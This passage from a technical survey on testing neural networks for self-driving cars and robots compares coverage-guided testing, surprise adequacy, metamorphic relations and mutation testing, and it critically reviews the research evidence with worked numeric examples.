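5. **Sort the replies.** Drop meaningless images. Put images that nobody can identify in a separate set, for testing whether the car responds cautiously. Keep clear objects from outside the nine classes, because a confident answer on a carriage is a finding even though no available label is right.
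6. **Compare the network's answers with the people's labels,** never with the label of the original image alone.
7. **Group the errors by likely cause,** and search for more examples of any cause that appears only once.

For a classifier, the quick look in step 4 already provides the label, so the team should count all 300 looks as labelling work or collect fewer images. The step saves far more time for segmentation, because a person can reject an unreadable street scene in seconds but may need more than an hour to outline everything in it.

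The team should also set aside perhaps 20 of its labels for images picked at random from the bottom of the ranking. If the network is right on all 20, it could still be wrong on up to about 14% of the images there (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), so this check can reveal only a widespread problem. Finding rarer confident errors requires a targeted search, such as KuK's, or new images of objects that the training data lacks.

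## How coverage-guided testing works, and what its critics found

Ranking images by uncertainty puts confident predictions last, however unusual the images are. Coverage-guided testing can pick an unusual image earlier because it selects images by the neurons they activate, regardless of how confident the network is. The first tools built on this idea reported thousands of errors in driving networks, but later studies found little evidence that higher coverage was the reason. Coverage is better supported as a way to show what a test suite has left untested.

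### From lines of code to neurons

If only one input in four billion triggers a bug, random tests will almost certainly miss it, but a code coverage report will show that the faulty line has never run. Some industries require full coverage for critical software. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) cites a space-software standard that requires tests to run every statement in software at two critical levels.

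Ordinary code coverage says almost nothing about a neural network, because nearly the same lines run for every image. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that ten random images were enough to run all the Python code behind each of their networks. In three driving networks, the same number of images activated only 2.5% to 3.9% of the neurons. Neuron coverage is this share:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold t / all neurons

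(The formula printed in the paper requires every test to activate the neuron, but the text and the algorithm require only one.)

Pei and colleagues illustrate the idea with a hypothetical network that sorts images into cars and faces. If an image of a clown activates both a "nose" neuron and a "red" neuron, the network might call it a car, and a test set without clowns would not reveal this error. Neuron coverage might not show that the test set lacks such a case, because it counts each neuron separately. An ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons without activating them together.

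A line of code either runs or does not, but a neuron's output is a continuous number, so the tester has to choose a threshold above which a neuron counts as covered. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, measured the coverage that unaltered test images achieved on DAVE-2, a steering network designed by Nvidia. Coverage fell from 78% at a threshold of 0 to 13% at 0.2, 2.5% at 0.5 and 0.7% at 0.75. Testers also have to decide what counts as one neuron. Pei and colleagues counted 1,560 in DAVE-2 and Harel-Canada and colleagues counted 82,669, probably because Pei's team counted each image filter once and Harel-Canada's counted it at every position in the image.

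### Splitting each neuron's range into bands

A single threshold treats a barely active neuron and a very active one alike. Ma and colleagues proposed a finer measure, *k-multisection neuron coverage*. The tester runs the training data through the network, notes the lowest and highest output of each neuron, and divides that range into k equal bands. The measure is the share of all bands that the tests reach:

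k-multisection coverage = bands reached, added up over all neurons / (k × number of neurons)

Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5, so there are five bands, each 2 wide. Four tests give outputs of 1, 3, 3.5 and 9. They reach the first, second and fifth bands, so the neuron's coverage is 60%. Plain neuron coverage with a threshold of 5 would count the neuron as covered because the output of 9 exceeds the threshold.

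*Neuron boundary coverage* gives each neuron two boundaries, its lowest and highest training outputs, and counts how many of these the tests go beyond. *Top-k neuron coverage* counts the neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

### The search loop

A coverage-guided search resembles the uncertainty search described earlier, but it keeps a record of what previous tests have activated:

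1. Run the seed images and record the neurons they activate.
2. Choose a seed and alter it, for example by darkening it.
3. Run the network on the new image and compare its active neurons with the record.
4. If the image activates a new neuron, add it to the suite and the seeds, and update the record. Otherwise, discard it.
5. Return to step 2, and stop at a target coverage or when the computing budget runs out.

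Suppose the roadside team darkens a bicycle photo, and the result activates two neurons that no earlier image had activated. The team keeps it. If the team then darkens a nearly identical photo and the same two neurons become active, it discards the second image because those neurons are already covered, whereas an uncertainty search could keep both.

The loop needs no labels, but it doesn't show whether the network's answer is wrong. The first two tools for driving networks, DeepXplore and DeepTest, solved this oracle problem in different ways.

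### DeepXplore: comparing several networks

DeepXplore runs several networks trained for the same task and looks for images on which they disagree. Suppose the roadside team has three classifiers, and all of them label a photo as a bicycle. DeepXplore picks one of them, j, at random and alters the photo by gradient ascent to increase

(sum of the other classifiers' bicycle probabilities) − λ₁ · (j's bicycle probability) + λ₂ · (output of an unused neuron)

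The first two terms push the classifiers towards different predictions. The third raises the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these terms, and the search moves to the next seed as soon as the classifiers disagree.

Pei and colleagues tested three versions of DAVE-2, which they had trained on 101,396 frames from a public dataset from Udacity, an online education company. The search could only brighten or darken the whole image. From 2,000 seeds per network, it found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 images that made the networks disagree. In one case a network correctly turned left, but on a slightly darker copy of the image it turned right, into a guardrail. A disagreement is not necessarily an error, because two different steering angles can both be safe.

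The coverage term contributed little to these numbers, judging by a smaller experiment on handwritten digits. Pei and colleagues ran the search three times with the term and three times without. Including it raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. They argue that the term is still worth including, because the images became more diverse and the missing ones were repeats of the same fault. Diversity rose by 7% to 30%, measured as the average distance between each new image and its seed. But two images can both be far from their seed and still be almost identical to each other, so this is weak evidence of variety.

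### DeepTest: keeping the steering consistent

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) developed DeepTest, which needs only one network. It assumes that fog, rain or a small change in camera angle should not much affect how the car steers. The tool reports an error when

(human driver's angle − predicted angle on the altered image)² > λ · MSE

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on unaltered images. Angles run from −1 to 1, which corresponds to 25 degrees either way, and λ is 5 in the main results. Taking the reported errors at face value, the MSE of the most accurate network was 0.05, so its prediction had to be more than √0.25 × 25, or 12.5 degrees, off. The least accurate had an MSE of 0.10 and could be off by up to 17.7 degrees. The rule is therefore more lenient towards worse networks, so their error counts are not directly comparable.

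The three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, placed second, third and sixth in a Udacity competition. DeepTest's coverage-guided search applies two randomly chosen alterations at once, such as a blur and a rotation. If the result activates a new neuron, the search keeps the image and tries those alterations again before others. On part of Chauffeur, 100 seed images activated 46% of the neurons. Tian and colleagues raised this to 75% with 7,000 images that each had a single alteration, while the guided search reached 88% with 254 images.

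The table shows the errors that DeepTest reported, and how many of them Tian and colleagues judged to be false alarms.

| Type of image | Rambo | Chauffeur | Epoch | Total | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single alterations | 49 | 152 | 129 | 330 | 27 |
| Rain | 27 | 650 | 64 | 741 | 23 |
| Fog | 4,112 | 201 | 135 | 4,448 | 34 |
| Coverage-guided combinations | 666 | 89 | 65 | 820 | 46 |
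| All | 4,854 | 1,092 | 393 | 6,339 | 130 |

Only 13% of the reported errors came from the coverage-guided search, while 65% came from a single weakness, Rambo's handling of fog. The guided images did cause larger errors than the rainy ones, since doubling λ to 10 cut the guided total from 820 to 597 but the rain total from 741 to 63. However, the guided images also combined several alterations, which may be enough to explain their larger errors. A comparison with random combinations of alterations, kept whether or not they raised coverage, would have shown what the coverage check added.

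*DeepHunter* (2018) turned the loop into a general tool. It alters images in batches, gives some seeds more attempts than others, discards images that people could not make sense of, and keeps a batch if it raises coverage. Testers can choose between plain neuron coverage and finer measures such as bands. Its developers also ran it on networks for ImageNet, according to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022). *FuzzInsight* (2026) adapts DeepHunter's design to compare ways of choosing seeds.

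### Three images and ten neurons

A team can also use coverage to rank existing images, and this ranking can differ from one based on uncertainty. Suppose a network has ten neurons and the team has three unlabelled images.

| Image | Neurons activated | Uncertainty score | Coverage added if labelled first | Coverage added after A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 6 | 0.60 | 60% | – |
| B | 1 to 6 | 0.58 | 60% | 0% |
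| C | 7 and 8 | 0.10 | 20% | 20% |

If the team can label two images, A is a good first choice by either method. The team would then pick B if it ranks by uncertainty, because B has the next highest score, but C if it ranks by coverage, because B activates nothing that A doesn't. B's uncertainty score is 0.58 whatever else the team has labelled, but coverage is measured across the whole suite, so the amount B adds drops from 60% to zero once A is included.

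Coverage therefore encourages some diversity automatically. If A and B are neighbouring video frames of the same half-hidden cyclist, skipping B saves a label. A team using uncertainty needs the minimum-distance rule described earlier to do the same. But B might instead show a different cyclist whom the network misclassifies for a different reason, and the team couldn't tell this from a record of active neurons. If the scores are one minus the maximum probability and the classifier is calibrated, C also has only a 10% chance of revealing an error, compared with 58% for B.

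Another difference is that neuron coverage can *saturate*. After A and C, only an image that activates neuron 9 or 10 can add coverage, and all other images tie at zero. Real networks can reach this point quickly. Pei and colleagues needed 12 seeds and about 12 seconds to activate every neuron they counted in each driving network, although they left out the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate. In one part of Rambo, 100 ordinary images activated 97% of the neurons, and the guided search raised this only to 98%. If the roadside team's first 30 images activate every neuron that its pool can activate, the team can't use neuron coverage to choose the other 170 images to label. Saturation may be one reason ranking by new coverage did no better than chance in the comparison with DuFP.

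Narrower bands delay saturation, but they give nearly every image almost the same score. An image can reach at most one band per neuron, so with 1,000 bands per neuron, nearly every image scores close to the maximum of 0.1%, and 200 images cover at most 20%. *DeepGini* points out that such a measure cannot rank single tests.

Coverage offers a simple stopping rule, such as testing until 90% of neurons have been active. Uncertainty scores have no natural end point, because some image is always the most uncertain one left. But a coverage target means little on its own, because coverage depends on the threshold for counting a neuron as active. On DAVE-2, changing this threshold moved coverage between 78% and 0.7% for the same tests.

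### Surprise adequacy: comparing with the training data

A neuron that no earlier test activated may have been active thousands of times in training. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) introduced *surprise adequacy* in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*. It compares each input with the training data instead of with the other tests. The tester records the outputs of a set of neurons, called an activation trace, for every training image and every candidate test. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes two versions of the score. One measures the distance between traces, and the other estimates how likely it is that the training data included a similar input.

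Suppose the trace has two neurons and the nearest training truck gives (0.9, 0.1). A new truck that gives (0.8, 0.2) is at a distance of 0.14, while a horse-drawn carriage that gives (0.5, 0.7) is at a distance of 0.72 and so is far more surprising. The carriage's score would be the same if the network were 99% sure that it is a truck, which would lower softmax uncertainty, or if the suite already contained ten carriages, which would reduce the coverage it adds. In the ten-neuron example, image C activates two neurons that are new to the suite, but it is not surprising if ordinary trucks activated them throughout training.

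The inputs with the highest surprise scores are not necessarily the best tests, since random noise can be extremely surprising. Kim, Feldt and Yoo want tests that are "sufficiently but not overtly surprising". A whole test suite can be judged by its *surprise coverage*. This divides a chosen range of surprise scores into equal buckets and measures the share that contain at least one test. With 20 buckets and tests in six of them, surprise coverage is 30%. A suite therefore scores higher if it mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Kim, Feldt and Yoo also sampled inputs by surprise score and retrained networks on them, which improved accuracy on adversarial inputs by up to 77.5%.

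### Does higher coverage mean more errors?

The early evidence for coverage came largely from adversarial images. Ma and colleagues measured how coverage changed when they added 10,000 adversarial images of digits to 10,000 ordinary ones. For one network and one attack, coverage rose from 39.7% to 52.3% with 10,000 bands per neuron, and boundary coverage rose from 9.1% to 16.2%. They concluded that higher coverage potentially indicates a better chance of finding defects. However, the second suite was twice as large, and more images of any kind can reach more bands. The experiment did not include a suite of 20,000 ordinary images for comparison.

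*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison, though on language models, between inputs that caused errors and inputs that merely contained noise. The inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones, so most of the increase came from adding new inputs, whether or not they caused errors.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*. Coverage measures divide the network's possible internal states into many small cells. In a preliminary study, Li and colleagues found adversarial images throughout this space, while natural images were very sparse. If each pattern of active and inactive neurons counts as a cell, ten neurons give 1,024 cells, and the 1,560 neurons in DAVE-2 give a 470-digit number of cells. The roadside team's 10,000 photos could reach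 at most 10,000 of them. If a search can find adversarial errors almost anywhere, reaching a new cell helps little. Li and colleagues conclude that earlier tools probably found errors because they searched for errors, not because they reached high coverage. DeepXplore's results on handwritten digits fit this explanation, since its search found more disagreements without the coverage term.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link between coverage and errors on a much larger scale. They modified two standard adversarial attacks by adding a term that rewards even activity across a layer's neurons. By varying the weight of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 suites of 100 images each for eight networks. Two of the networks were versions of DAVE-2, tested on Udacity images. They then correlated the suites' coverage with the share of images that caused an error, separately for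 each network, attack and threshold.

Of the 64 results, only two were strongly positive (above 0.7), and 33 were negative. The table shows the correlations for the driving networks. The other combination of network and attack has no reported correlations.

| Network and attack | Threshold 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, Carlini–Wagner | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.21 |
| DAVE-2, projected gradient descent | 0.30 | −0.16 | −0.45 | −0.34 |
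| DAVE-2 variant, projected gradient descent | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

This is good evidence that raising neuron coverage is not a reliable way to find errors, but weaker evidence that it does harm. About two thirds of the negative correlations were weaker than −0.3, and the added coverage term also competes with the attack. As the term's weight rose from 0 to 100,000, the average share of images that caused an error fell from 65% to 35%, but a term that rewarded something unrelated to coverage might have had a similar effect.

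The driving results have two further weaknesses. At a threshold of 0.75, the method lowered DAVE-2's coverage by 16% on average, so it was a poor test of what happens when coverage rises. On the variant, at a threshold of 0.2, it raised coverage by 27%, but the correlation with errors was still −0.10. Harel-Canada and colleagues also treated each two-degree interval of steering angle as a class, so a shift from 3.9 to 4.1 degrees could count as an error even though it would hardly matter on the road.

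They also measured how natural the suites' images were and whether the suites favoured some of the network's answers over others. Higher coverage went with less natural images in 44 of 64 results, which is consistent with the invalid images that coverage-guided tools produced in the studies described above. Higher coverage could also favour some answers, because certain classes activate more neurons. For example, if trucks activate more of the roadside classifier's neurons than bicycles do, a search for coverage may produce more images that the classifier labels as trucks.

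Other studies reached similar conclusions. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that improving coverage did not make networks more robust. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated and extended an earlier comparison, and confirmed that coverage-driven methods were less effective than gradient-based attacks at finding defects and improving robustness. Neither study compared coverage with uncertainty ranking, but both weaken the case for using coverage to find errors.

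### NLC, an attempt to do without thresholds

Some researchers responded by designing better measures. Yuan and colleagues published one called NLC (short for NeuraL Coverage) in 2023. It uses neurons' continuous outputs instead of thresholds, and considers how neurons in a layer vary together. For a layer of m neurons, the formula is

NLC = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |covariance of neurons i and j|

and the network's total is the sum over its layers. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, so NLC rises when outputs are more spread out and when neurons vary together.

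Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC is not really a coverage measure, because adding tests can lower it. If two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 from a single neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the suite still contains the original tests. Neuron coverage and band coverage cannot fall when tests are added, because a neuron or band stays covered once a test has reached it.

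Yuan and colleagues had avoided this problem by ignoring new tests that would lower the value, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the value is 25, and adding 10 and −10 raises it to 62.5. If 10 and −10 come first, the value is 100 and the other two tests are ignored. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times and found that the lowest value was up to 4.2% below the highest on a set of small photographs, and up to 10.4% below it on ImageNet.

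They also found that NLC has no upper limit, so a tester cannot turn it into a percentage or tell when to stop. In every case they examined, the last layer contributed over 89% of the total, so the other layers had little effect on it. They accept that NLC could still help to guide a test generator, because that only requires comparing how useful one image is with another.

### What coverage is still good for

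Research on coverage dipped in 2021, when doubts about the existing measures were growing, and recovered from 2022, according to the survey by Guo and colleagues. Many newer measures try to identify the neurons that matter. One traces the most influential neurons from layer to layer, treats each chain as a decision path, and counts how many different paths the tests use. This addresses the complaint that neuron coverage treats decisive and irrelevant neurons alike, but it does not mean the new measures find more errors. Ren and colleagues included two recent measures in their study and still found almost no link between coverage and errors. Guo and colleagues list the relationship between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

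A stronger reply is that the critics judged coverage by the wrong standard. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues point out that a suite of only adversarial images may reveal many errors while leaving ordinary inputs untested. Such a suite should have low coverage, so a weak correlation between coverage and errors is not a failure of the measure. This is a reasonable defence of coverage as a description of a suite, but it abandons the assumption behind most coverage-guided generation, which is that inputs that add coverage are more likely to reveal errors.

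Some evidence suggests that coverage describes variety well. Ren and colleagues found that it tracked the diversity of test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and the balance between categories in 30. Coverage-driven tools may also find different faults from other methods. In the 2022 replication, retraining a network on gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had found, even when the researchers limited those methods to the same general kind of alteration as the attacks.

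Perhaps the best use of coverage is to find gaps in a test suite. If a neuron is never active, the suite has not tested how the network behaves when it is, although high coverage does not show that the network works. In the ten-neuron example, A, B and C leave neurons 9 and 10 inactive. The team could look for training images that activate neuron 9. If they all show wet roads at night, the suite probably needs some such scenes. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues suggest reporting coverage separately for each layer, much as programmers report it for each file, so that high coverage in one layer does not hide low coverage in another.

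This approach also has limits. Some neurons may never activate on any real road image, just as some lines of a program can never run. Others may respond to a mixture of features that nobody can name, so the team wouldn't know what to photograph. A simple checklist of weather, lighting and road users would also show that a suite has no night scenes, without any access to the network, so coverage is more useful for finding gaps that the checklist omits.

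To find out which measures do this well, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues recommend building a series of test suites, each adding tests to the one before, and checking how much each measure changes. They also recommend comparing coverage with a suite's ability to detect known faults. Because there is no comprehensive collection of real faults in neural networks, they suggest planting artificial ones.

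## Altering the input or altering the network: mutation-based testing

Uncertainty-based and coverage-guided searches both mutate inputs to make new candidates, but they keep different ones. The term *mutation testing* also covers model mutation, in which the tester plants faults in copies of the network, called *mutants*, and grades a test suite by how many mutants it exposes. Input mutation also lets the tester detect some errors without labelling the new images.

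### Checking one output against another

A *metamorphic relation* states how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. Suppose a steering network predicts 5 degrees to the right on a dry road. It should predict about the same angle if the tester adds light rain, and about 5 degrees to the left if the tester mirrors the image. If it predicts only 2 degrees to the left for the mirrored image, the two predictions are 3 degrees apart after allowing for the mirroring, so at least one is wrong by 1.5 degrees or more. The tester doesn't know which one, or what the correct angle is.

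Some relations require the output to change in other ways. One relation in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) requires the vehicle to slow down when day turns to night. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) tests detectors that combine lidar data from several vehicles. It inserts an object into a scene, and the detector should then detect the new object as well as everything it found before.

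A metamorphic relation gives false alarms on images for which it does not hold. Light rain should hardly affect steering, but a careful driver might steer differently in rain heavy enough to hide the lane markings. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) includes a relation that adds snow while keeping the lane's direction and angle. This relation holds only if the image generator leaves the lane visible and in place.

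The mirror relation fails more easily. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) assumes a front camera mounted in the middle of the car. If the camera were 10 centimetres off centre, the mirrored image would make the car appear 20 centimetres out of position. Mirroring also moves oncoming traffic to the other side of the road and turns a left arrow into a right arrow. There is no reason to expect a network trained only for driving on the right to handle such a scene. The Mars network similarly needed extra training before its developers could use flip consistency as a search goal.

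The tester also has to decide how closely the outputs must match. In the lidar study, requiring identical outputs would have produced many false alarms, because detected boxes shift slightly whenever the scene changes. The study's program also discards unrealistic scenes and tries the alteration again. *AutoMT* (2025), which extracts relations from traffic rules, rejects an altered test if it fails any of three yes-or-no checks.

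A network can also satisfy a relation and still be wrong. One that always steers straight ahead satisfies both the rain relation and the mirror relation on every image. A classifier that labels a horse-drawn carriage as a truck in both dry and rainy images also satisfies the rain relation, so metamorphic testing can miss the same confident errors that an uncertainty ranking misses.

Ayerdi and colleagues use the size of a violation as an uncertainty score. Their program alters each camera frame, runs the network again, and measures how far the new steering angle is from the expected one. They tried five alterations: lower brightness, higher contrast, noise, blur and mirroring. On a small physical car, the method detected up to 65% of anomalies in the surroundings, such as fog, and up to 100% of those caused by badly trained networks. In a simulator, the figures were 54% and 88%. They report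 that it matched or beat dropout and ensembles, and it needs only one extra run per frame. These percentages are the best results, so a tester would still have to find out which alteration works for a given network.

### DeepMutation and the mutation score

Model mutation comes from ordinary software testing, where a tool might change a plus sign in a program to a minus sign and rerun the tests. If a test that used to pass now fails, the suite has *killed* the mutant (the altered program). The traditional *mutation score* is the share of mutants killed. A suite that kills 7 of 10 mutants scores 0.7, and the three survivors show what kinds of fault it misses.

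*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) adapts this idea to neural networks. It defines 16 *mutation operators*, or ways of planting a fault. Half change the training data or training program, so each mutant requires a new training run. The other half change a network that has already been trained.

| What the operator changes | Possible changes | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Duplicate, mislabel, delete or reorder examples, or add noise to them | Yes |
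| Training program | Remove a layer, add a layer, or remove a layer's activation functions | Yes |
| Weights and neurons | Add noise to weights, shuffle a neuron's weights, block a neuron, invert its activation, or swap two neurons | No |
| Layers of the trained network | Deactivate a layer, add a layer, or remove a layer's activation functions | No |

(An activation function is the step that makes a neuron's output more than a weighted sum of its inputs.)

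The tester discards every test image that the original network gets wrong, then runs each mutant on the remaining images. In the experiments, the researchers also dropped mutants that misclassified more than about 20% of these images, because they differed too much from the original.

The traditional score does not work well for networks, because a single changed answer among thousands of images is enough to kill a mutant, and a large suite will kill nearly all of them. *DeepMutation* therefore counts classes:

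mutation score = classes killed, added up over all mutants / (number of mutants × number of classes)

For a given mutant, a test suite kills a class if the mutant misclassifies at least one image of that class that the original network got right. Suppose the roadside team makes ten mutants of its nine-class classifier and its suite exposes seven. Four of these fail only on bicycles, and the other three each fail on four classes. That makes 4 + 12 = 16 kills out of a possible 90, so the score is 0.18, whereas the share of mutants exposed is 0.7.

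The researchers tested the score on two networks that classify handwritten digits and one that classifies small photographs. Test suites drawn evenly from all ten classes always scored higher than suites drawn mostly from one class. This is weak evidence, because a score that counts classes is naturally higher for a suite that covers more of them. The even suites also caused a higher average error rate on the mutants, which does not depend on counting classes, but the difference was often small. For one of the digit networks, for example, the error rates on test images were 4.4% for the even suites and 4.1% for the others, using the mutation operators that need no retraining.

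Scores for single classes may be more useful. On the same digit network, images of the digit 3 had the lowest score, 6.25% out of a possible 10%, which suggests that the suite needs more varied 3s. *DeepMetis* (2021) automates this improvement by generating new inputs that raise the mutation score, so it uses both input mutation and model mutation.

### How closely mutants resemble real faults

A mutation score helps find real faults only if tests that expose mutants also expose real faults. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, checked this on 86 real faults in classifiers. They compared DeepCrime, which plants faults before training, with DeepMutation++, which succeeds *DeepMutation* and alters trained networks. They trained each network five times and recorded how often each test input exposed the mutant and how often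 it exposed the real fault.

Suppose a mutant gives a wrong answer to image A in all five runs and to image B in two. The real fault causes a wrong answer to A in three runs, to B in two and to image C in five. The overlap is 3 + 2 = 5 wrong answers. Dividing by the mutant's total of 7 gives a *coupling strength* of 0.71, which is high because most of the mutant's wrong answers overlap with the fault's. To measure similarity in both directions, the researchers divide the overlap by the sum of the larger counts for each image, 5 + 2 + 5 = 12, which gives 0.42. This is lower because it also counts the fault's wrong answers to image C, which the mutant never gets wrong.

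DeepCrime's mutants had the highest typical coupling on 56 of the 86 faults and the highest typical similarity on 64, with ties counted in its favour. But the similarity was still low, with medians between about 0.15 and 0.25 for DeepCrime's operators and below 0.20 for every DeepMutation++ operator. A good mutation score is therefore only a rough sign that a test suite would find real faults. The study left out regression, so it provides no direct evidence about steering networks.

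Planting faults before training is also slow. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) cites a comparison on a small digit network in which mutation analysis took less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++ and more than 123 hours with DeepCrime. *TensorMutation* trains a separate network to predict how a fault in training would change the weights, then applies the predicted change directly. On 12 real faults, its median similarity was 0.181, compared with 0.130 for DeepCrime and 0.058 for DeepMutation++. Random weight changes of the same size reached 0.117, which was not significantly different statistically from *TensorMutation*'s result, so much of the benefit may come from the size of the change. All the networks were small, simple classifiers.

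### Dropout runs as mutants

Dropout blocks neurons, as does one of the operators in *DeepMutation*. Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019), in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, describe each dropout run as a mutant and use 50 of them to rank unlabelled images. The variant of the variation ratio that gave 0.76 in the earlier example is therefore the share of mutants that disagreed with the original network, 38 out of 50.

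The main difference is how the tester adds up the results. In this table, × means that a mutant's output differs from the original network's.

| | Mutant 1 | Mutant 2 | Mutant 3 | Mutant 4 | Mutant 5 | Share that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | × | × | × | – | – | 0.6 |
| Image B | × | × | – | – | – | 0.4 |
| Image C | – | – | – | × | – | 0.2 |

Uncertainty ranking adds up each row, so a tester who can label only two images would choose A and B. The traditional mutation score instead counts the columns in which at least one image exposes the mutant. Together, the three images expose four of the five mutants, for a score of 0.8. A and C alone would also expose four, while A and B would expose only three, because B exposes no mutant that A misses.

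Ranking by disagreement needs no labels, but the mutation score in *DeepMutation* does, because the tester must first remove the images that the original network gets wrong. An uncertainty ranking is meant to find those images. If the roadside team's 200 labels revealed 60 errors, the team would calculate the mutation score from the other 140 images, so the score would not reflect the errors.

The two methods still tend to favour similar images. *DeepMutation* notes that images near the boundary between classes expose more mutants, and these images also have low margins. The mutants may therefore not give a tester more information than a single run does. Ma, Papadakis and colleagues measured how strongly different scores correlated with errors. A score based on the mutants' predicted labels had a correlation of 0.47 on small photographs and 0.48 on clothing, compared with 0.44 and 0.49 for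 the maximum softmax probability from one run.

Some evidence suggests that blocking neurons makes comparatively realistic mutants. In the study of 86 faults, it had the highest coupling of the eight operators that alter trained networks, with a median of about 0.50. It ranked first both at the tool's default setting and across a range of settings from 1% to 100% of neurons. But the study did not test dropout, which switches off a new selection of neurons on every run.

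### UAMTERS: grading suites with uncertain mutants

*UAMTERS* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses dropout to grade test suites instead of ranking images. It assesses whether a test suite for object detectors in robots reveals failures that appear when a detector becomes less certain. Each mutant is a detector with a particular dropout setting, and its output varies from run to run.

One operator switches off single neurons at nine rates, from 10% to 50%. The other uses *DropBlock*, which switches off patches of neighbouring neurons, and combines the nine rates with five patch sizes. This gives 9 + 45 = 54 mutants per detector. The researchers inserted the dropout layers late in each network, usually in the last three convolutional layers of a shared component.

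To compare a mutant with the original detector, they sort the detected objects into three groups. A *match* has the same label in both outputs and boxes that overlap by more than half. A *miss* appears only in the original's output, and a *ghost* only in the mutant's. The traditional score counts a mutant as killed if at least one image produces misses or ghosts significantly more often than chance over repeated runs. UAMTERS adds 19 scores:

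- Three scores use the shares of misses, ghosts, and both together. If a mutant matches eight of the original's ten objects and adds two ghosts, the combined score is (2 + 2)/(8 + 2 + 2) = 0.33.
- One score measures how far the boxes of matched objects have shifted.
- Fifteen scores measure the change in uncertainty between the original and the mutant, using five uncertainty measures for each of the three groups.

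The three cases are a robot that removes stickers from laptops, one that finds screws in order to take laptops apart, and TIAGo Pro, a general-purpose robot that detects faces. Together they have eight detectors and eight test suites. The table gives the traditional and combined scores for four of the detectors.

| Detector | Test suite | Traditional score | Combined object score |
|---|---|---|---|
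| Faces (YuNet) | 1 to 3 faces per image | 1.000 | 0.662 |
| | 4 to 9 faces | 1.000 | 0.496 |
| | 10 or more faces | 1.000 | 0.327 |
| Screws (YOLOv11) | Normal lighting | 0.204 | 0.000 |
| | Varied exposure | 1.000 | 0.008 |
| Stickers (Faster R-CNN) | Real photographs | 1.000 | 0.010 |
| | First synthetic set | 1.000 | 0.028 |
| | Second synthetic set | 1.000 | 0.043 |
| Stickers (SSD300) | Real photographs | 1.000 | 0.635 |
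| | First synthetic set | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| | Second synthetic set | 1.000 | 0.515 |

The traditional score often reaches its maximum for every suite, a problem that *DeepMutation* predicted for large suites. The combined score still separates the suites, and the differences between them were statistically significant for all eight detectors. However, the traditional score separated the two screw suites more clearly than the combined score did.

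A higher score may not mean a better suite. Lu and colleagues have no independent measure of quality, such as the number of real faults each suite finds. The ranking can also depend on the detector, since the real sticker photographs score lowest with Faster R-CNN and highest with SSD300. A team therefore could not use these scores to call one set of images better in general.

The researchers also checked whether the scores rise with the dropout rate. The combined score did, with rank correlations of at least 0.88 for every detector. This is expected, because switching off more neurons changes more of the output. For the face detectors, however, some uncertainty scores fell as the dropout rate rose. For matched objects, Lu and colleagues suggest that the mutants lose the difficult faces first, leaving easy ones whose boxes stay stable. The 15 uncertainty scores also overlap heavily. For missed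 objects, four of the five measures have identical average values on every detector and suite.

None of the cases involves driving, although the same scores could be used to compare a pedestrian detector with its mutants. The study compares different scores on the same dropout mutants, so it does not show that dropout makes better mutants than the older operators.

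## Which approach finds more errors for the same labelling effort

Researchers can rank the same unlabelled images by uncertainty, neuron coverage or surprise adequacy, then compare the methods by counting the errors near the top of each ranking. In classification, simple uncertainty scores usually find far more errors than neuron coverage or random selection. In the broadest recent comparison, a form of surprise adequacy found even more, although that result needs checking. Neuron coverage did best on steering networks in the same study, but the researchers tested no uncertainty score that works for steering.

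### Setting up a fair comparison

To compare methods, researchers usually take a pool of images that people have already labelled, hide the labels, and have each method rank the images. They then reveal the labels of, say, the first 200 images in each ranking and count the network's mistakes. Every method must rank the same pool for the same network, and any labels it needs for tuning should count towards its 200.

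The comparison must include random selection. In the roadside example it finds 10 errors on average, but a single random draw could easily find between 4 and 16, so the researchers should repeat it and average the results. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, show why this baseline matters. Retraining on images chosen by various methods usually raised accuracy, but some coverage methods raised it less than random selection did.

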